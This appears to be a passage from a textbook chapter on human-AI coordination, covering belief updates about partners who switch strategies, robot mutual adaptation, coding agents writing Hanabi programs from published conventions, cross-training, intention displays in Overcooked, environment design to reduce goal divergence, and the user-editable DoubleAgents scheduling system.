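### People who change while the assistant watches

The update formula multiplies the probabilities of everything the person has done, which makes sense only if the person has followed one convention throughout. Albrecht and colleagues give the extreme example of a partner who switches at random between always choosing A and always choosing B. Once the partner has chosen both, each hypothesis has probability 0 and the belief collapses, as it does in SPARTA after an unexpected hint.

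They also examine a version that adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. This works for the switching partner, but it can be wrong about a steady one. If a partner always chooses A, and the alternative hypothesis is that they choose A half the time, the belief settles at 2/3 for the correct hypothesis and 1/3 for the alternative, however long the partner keeps choosing A.

Another remedy is to let old evidence fade. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins and colleagues give less weight to older exchanges, partly because a partner may have changed since then. One way to do this is to raise the probability of an observation from $\tau$ turns ago to the power $\gamma^\tau$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. (Their printed formula multiplies the probability by the weight instead, which would have no effect, because the factor is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out.)

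Suppose a person follows one convention for ten turns and then switches, and each action is equally strong evidence. Without fading, the new convention needs eleven actions to overtake the old one, but with $\gamma=0.8$ it needs only three. However, fading also means that the evidence about a steady partner can never count for more than five fresh observations, so the assistant reacts more strongly to a single slip.

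A person may also change what they do in response to the assistant, and a robot can estimate how readily they will. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. They can turn the table in two ways, and the robot considers one better. The robot keeps a belief over the person's *adaptability*, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's way if it insists. It keeps trying to turn the table its preferred way if the person seems adaptable, and otherwise follows the person's choice.

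The person's adaptability can reverse the robot's decision in the room with the chairs. After the person has picked up a chair, the robot estimates only a 0.09 probability that they are following "table first". Let $\alpha$ be the probability that someone who had other plans comes over when they see the robot waiting at the table. The person then comes with probability $0.09+0.91\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.37, this exceeds the threshold of $3/7$ and the robot should go to the table.

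## Can the human and the assistant agree on a convention openly?

The robot can ask "table first?" before either of them moves, instead of waiting at the heavy table to see whether the person comes over. If the person says yes, the robot doesn't have to infer a convention from seeing them pick up a chair. But both have to understand what they agreed to, and "table first" is unclear in a room with two tables. Both also have to be able to carry out the agreement, and a person with a bad back may not be able to lift a table. And one of them needs to notice when the agreement no longer fits, such as when the table won't go through the door.

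### A written convention for programs that have never met

Hanabi players can agree to use the H-Group's published conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave the first level of these conventions to *coding agents*, language models that can write, run and revise programs. (This level is unrelated to level 1 of off-belief learning.) Each agent had two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi. Other runs got the same task without the conventions. Every run had a differently worded task description and no access to the other runs. The finished programs then played without further help from the language model.

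The table shows average two-player scores without and then with the written conventions. The partners were programs from other runs of the same model, a community-made bot that follows the same first-level conventions, and the human proxies from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

| Model | Other runs: without | With | Convention bot: without | With | Human proxies: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
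| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.19 | 0.93 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 4.88 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.97 | 7.42 | 7.13 | 10.05 | 13.68 | 8.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.60 | 10.49 | 6.02 | 12.79 | 11.08 | 13.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 | 18.26 | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 | 19.09 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 21.11 | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 20.80 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

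The text helped most with the convention bot. Paired with it, Fable's programs scored close to the 21.05 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. Level 4 of off-belief learning, which was not given the text, scored only 5.19 with the bot, although separately trained copies of level 4 play well together.

When programs from the same model played together, the text raised the score only for the two strongest models, and agreement may not be the reason. Without the text, Astra's programs already scored almost as much with programs from other runs (19.43) as with their own copies (19.69), so there was little incompatibility to remove. The conventions probably just made them better players. Sol's programs did have a coordination problem, scoring 21.93 with their own copies and 18.74 with programs from other runs. The text nearly closed this gap, but mainly by lowering the score with their own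 copies to 18.59.

When the three weakest models had the text, they did worse both with other runs and with their own copies, so they apparently had trouble turning the rules into a working program. Knowing a convention is easier than applying it. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed four of the stronger models without the text, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions but only 42% to 75% on worked examples.

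The text made no consistent difference with the human proxies. The people these proxies imitate may use more than the first level of the H-Group system, so a program that follows only that level would share only part of their convention.

Partners with the same text still have to make some decisions themselves. The instructions to the coding agents warned that others might differ in tactics, in how much risk they accept and in how they break ties. For example, programs that know the finesse use it at different rates. In three-player games, Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 43% of the situations that allowed a finesse, and the team completed the move in 32%. The convention bot gave the hint in 56.5% of such situations. Without the text, Astra's programs almost never gave the hint and never completed the move.

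Some programs also check whether the convention still fits. One of Astra's programs models what its partner believes about the partner's own cards. If this model contradicts the cards the program can see in the partner's hand, the program goes back to the literal content of the hints.

Chirra and colleagues then used the written programs to guide a neural network's self-play. The network minimised

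$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}},$$

where the first term falls as the network scores more with its own copy, and the second falls as it gives more probability to the action that the written program would choose. The version based on Astra's programs averaged 24.14 with other runs, 21.97 with the convention bot and 21.75 with the human proxies. The text thus selected the convention, and self-play made the network skilled at using it.

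All of these partners were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that coordination with people would be safe or effective. A program applies its reading of the text in every game, while a person may forget a rule or misapply it under pressure.

### Swapping roles

Most joint tasks have no published conventions, and people often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down. In *cross-training*, members of a human team swap jobs to learn what the others need from them. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah adapted this for robots in 2013. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that the person and the robot first practise in their usual roles and then swap. Suppose the person usually places screws and the robot drills them in. If, after the swap, the person drills each screw as soon as it is in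 place, the robot can learn that they prefer this to waiting for a full row. The person also learns what the robot's job is like.

Nikolaidis and Shah tested the method on a simple place-and-drill task, against a comparison group that trained the robot with standard reinforcement learning. According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), role-swapping significantly improved the team's performance, and people who had swapped roles viewed the robot much more positively. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) reports that a 2015 study of cross-training for assembly work also found more similar mental models, better perceived robot performance and more trust.

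It is unclear whether an independent team has replicated these results. The comparison also doesn't show why cross-training helps, because it gives the robot better information about the person and the person a better idea of the robot's job. If most of the benefit comes from the robot's information, cross-training is a good way to build a model of the person rather than a way to reach an agreement. Later field work has borrowed the idea without measuring its effect. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) describes a robot inspection project in which the engineers explained each robot's abilities to the other participants before an inspection.

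### Showing the person what the AI will do

An assistant can also show its plan during the task. This is hard for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because many choose one action at a time and have no explicit plan to show. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate network to predict an *Overcooked* agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game. The human player saw the predictions as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor.

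Their experiment had 87 participants in three groups, who saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Everyone played in five kitchens, once with a self-play agent and once with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. The real predictions significantly raised the score in four kitchens and helped with both agents. Random predictions didn't help, so the arrows had to be informative. In the fifth kitchen, the obvious plan was for one player to fill the pots and the other to serve, and their paths hardly crossed. The display made no difference there, presumably because the players had little left to coordinate.

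People who saw the real predictions also felt better able to tell what the agent was going to do. They rated the cooperation as more efficient than people without a display did, but the difference wasn't significant. The predictions were right for 60% to 87% of the agent's actions, depending on the kitchen and the agent, and were usually less accurate with people than with artificial partners.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure workload, although watching the arrows takes attention. They slowed the game to five steps per second to give people more time, so in a faster game the display might help less or tire people more.

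The agents were identical in all three groups, so the whole improvement came from people adjusting to them. If the arrows show that the agent is about to take the lower path, the person can take the upper one but can't ask the agent to take it instead. People had already learned to keep out of the self-play agent's way in Cramped Room, and a display lets them do this sooner. Giving way may be worth the higher score when the person doesn't care which path they take. When they do care, a higher score can hide that they always give way.

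The person has more say in the convention if they can reply to the assistant. In the *Overcooked* interface of *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), the assistant shows its next action, such as "get lettuce", and the person can instruct it with a command. The paper notes that knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict their behaviour when several strategies are equally valid, which is when an instruction is most useful.

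### Removing the hose

A designer can sometimes change the surroundings so that the person and the robot have less to agree on. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse. The person expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot uses the hose because that is the most efficient plan. This waters the plants, as the person asked, but water also hits the heat lamps, which shatter, and the plants catch fire.

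Sikes and colleagues describe a situation as the set of facts that are true in it. If $s^H$ is the final situation that the person expects and $s^R$ is the one that the robot produces, the *goal state divergence* is the set of facts that are true in only one of them:

$$s^H\,\triangle\,s^R.$$

In a simplified version of the greenhouse, the person expects only "plants watered", but the robot also produces "lamps broken" and "fire". The divergence then contains those two facts.

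The designer may not know which plan the person has in mind or which one the robot will choose. Sikes and colleagues therefore compute the smallest and largest number of differing facts over all pairs of plans, $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$. They look for the cheapest set of changes $\xi$ that keeps both numbers within chosen limits:

$$\xi^*=\arg\min_{\xi}\,C(\xi)\quad\text{such that}\quad D_{\min}(\xi)\leq\ell\;\text{ and }\;D_{\max}(\xi)\leq k.$$

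Here $C(\xi)$ is the cost of the changes. The program tries each change on its own, then every pair, and so on. In the simplified greenhouse, $D_{\min}$ is 0, because the robot might use the pail, and $D_{\max}$ is 2. Moving the hose further away makes the robot less likely to use it but leaves $D_{\max}$ at 2, because a plan to fetch the hose still exists. Removing the hose reduces $D_{\max}$ to 0, and the person then gets what they expect whichever plan the robot follows.

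Considering every possible plan makes the guarantee strong, but it can lead to bigger changes than necessary because the robot might never have fetched a distant hose anyway. On standard planning problems, the method took 4 seconds to 2 minutes on average, while checking possible changes one by one took 18 seconds to 7.5 minutes. These tests measured computing time and involved no people.

The person doesn't have to read a text or watch a display, but the method needs a model of what they believe about the robot. Sikes and colleagues assume the designer already has this model. If the person expects something that isn't in it, the guarantee fails. The method also compares only final situations, so a robot that waters the plants correctly but keeps blocking the person's way has a divergence of 0, unless the designer adds facts that record what happened along the way.

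### Instructions that the user can read and edit

In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that they built for inviting speakers to a seminar. The system plans from instructions that its user can inspect and change. They call these instructions "policies", but unlike a policy in game theory, the instructions cover only some situations. For example, one tells the system to ask every speaker about every date if it hasn't contacted anyone yet.

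The system works through each day as follows:

1. It summarises which dates are filled and who has replied.
2. It selects the instructions that apply and highlights them for the user.
3. It proposes a plan, which the user can approve, edit or reject.
4. It drafts the emails and sends them once the user approves.
5. It checks whether the existing instructions cover each reply. If they don't, it asks the user what to do and saves the answer as a new instruction.

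For example, a professor may ask to speak over Zoom when no instruction mentions online talks. The system then asks the organiser whether to allow it. In a test with 100 replies, the system correctly judged whether the instructions covered a reply in 93% of cases, compared with 88% for a version that couldn't see the instructions. Selecting the right instructions was harder. The system scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 means it picked exactly the instructions users had approved. Users therefore still have good reason to check its plans.

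Ten people used DoubleAgents in two sessions to schedule four simulated speakers. Between the sessions, their average rating of mental demand fell from 2.90 to 2.13 out of 7. Their effort rating fell from 3.20 to 1.88, which just missed significance (p = 0.054). They relied on the system more in the second session (5.75 compared with 4.90, p = 0.02), and reliance was higher among people who found the warnings about uncovered replies useful. They remained reluctant to let it send clarification emails without asking them (average comfort rating 3.9). These emails often deal with cases that no instruction covers.

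The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain the lower effort. All participants were between 21 and 30 and used AI tools every day, which may have made them more willing to delegate.

Two experienced organisers then used the system for three real events. Preparing the first, a seminar series with ten dates, took four days and five meetings, partly because the researchers were still getting the system to run smoothly. The organiser rewrote her invitation and follow-up emails more than four times and added details that the system couldn't have known, such as an earlier conversation on Discord. The second organiser had a simpler event and needed two days. Stating what one wants can therefore take more work than a single small event would justify. Reusing the instructions spreads that work over several events, but they also need updating. For her second series, the first organiser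 changed the interval between reminders from two working days to four, because some senior academics answered late or asked her to write again the next month.

The organiser had agreed to the instructions, but the speakers hadn't. Before the real emails went out, the organiser rehearsed with a language model playing the speakers. The rehearsals therefore also relied on assumed human policies, though the organiser could see how the simulated speakers behaved and correct their descriptions.

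### When people don't do what they agreed to

People can break an agreement without bad intentions. In the second seminar series, one speaker received a date and then asked for a different one because their schedule had changed. Others may forget what they agreed to, or say yes to a robot just to end the conversation. Similarly, some users accept only part of an assistant's advice.

The room with the table and chairs shows how reliable an agreement has to be. Suppose that without one, the robot would carry chairs for 4 points. If the person has agreed to "table first" and keeps to it with probability $f$, the table plan is worth $1+7f$, so the agreement gains $7f-3$ points per room. If making it costs $c$ points once and it applies to $n$ similar rooms, it pays off when

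$$n\,(7f-3)>c.$$

If the agreement initially loses 6 points, a person who keeps it 95% of the time makes up the loss by the second room. A person who keeps it 60% of the time makes up the loss only in the sixth room, and one who keeps it 40% of the time never does, because the robot would have done better with the chairs.

A robot that sets the probability to 1 as soon as the person says yes is therefore back to its original mistake. It should treat the answer as strong evidence and keep watching. Suppose that it gives a probability of 0.9 to the person keeping the agreement, and then sees them pick up a chair. If everyone who breaks the agreement follows "chairs first", the earlier probabilities of picking up a chair (0.05 and 0.9) give a new belief of

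$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.9}=\frac13.$$

This is below the threshold of $3/7$, so the robot should carry chairs or check with the person, who may only be clearing a path to the table. A truthful answer to "still table first?" would have been worth 0.3 points before the person picked up the chair, and is now worth about 1.3.
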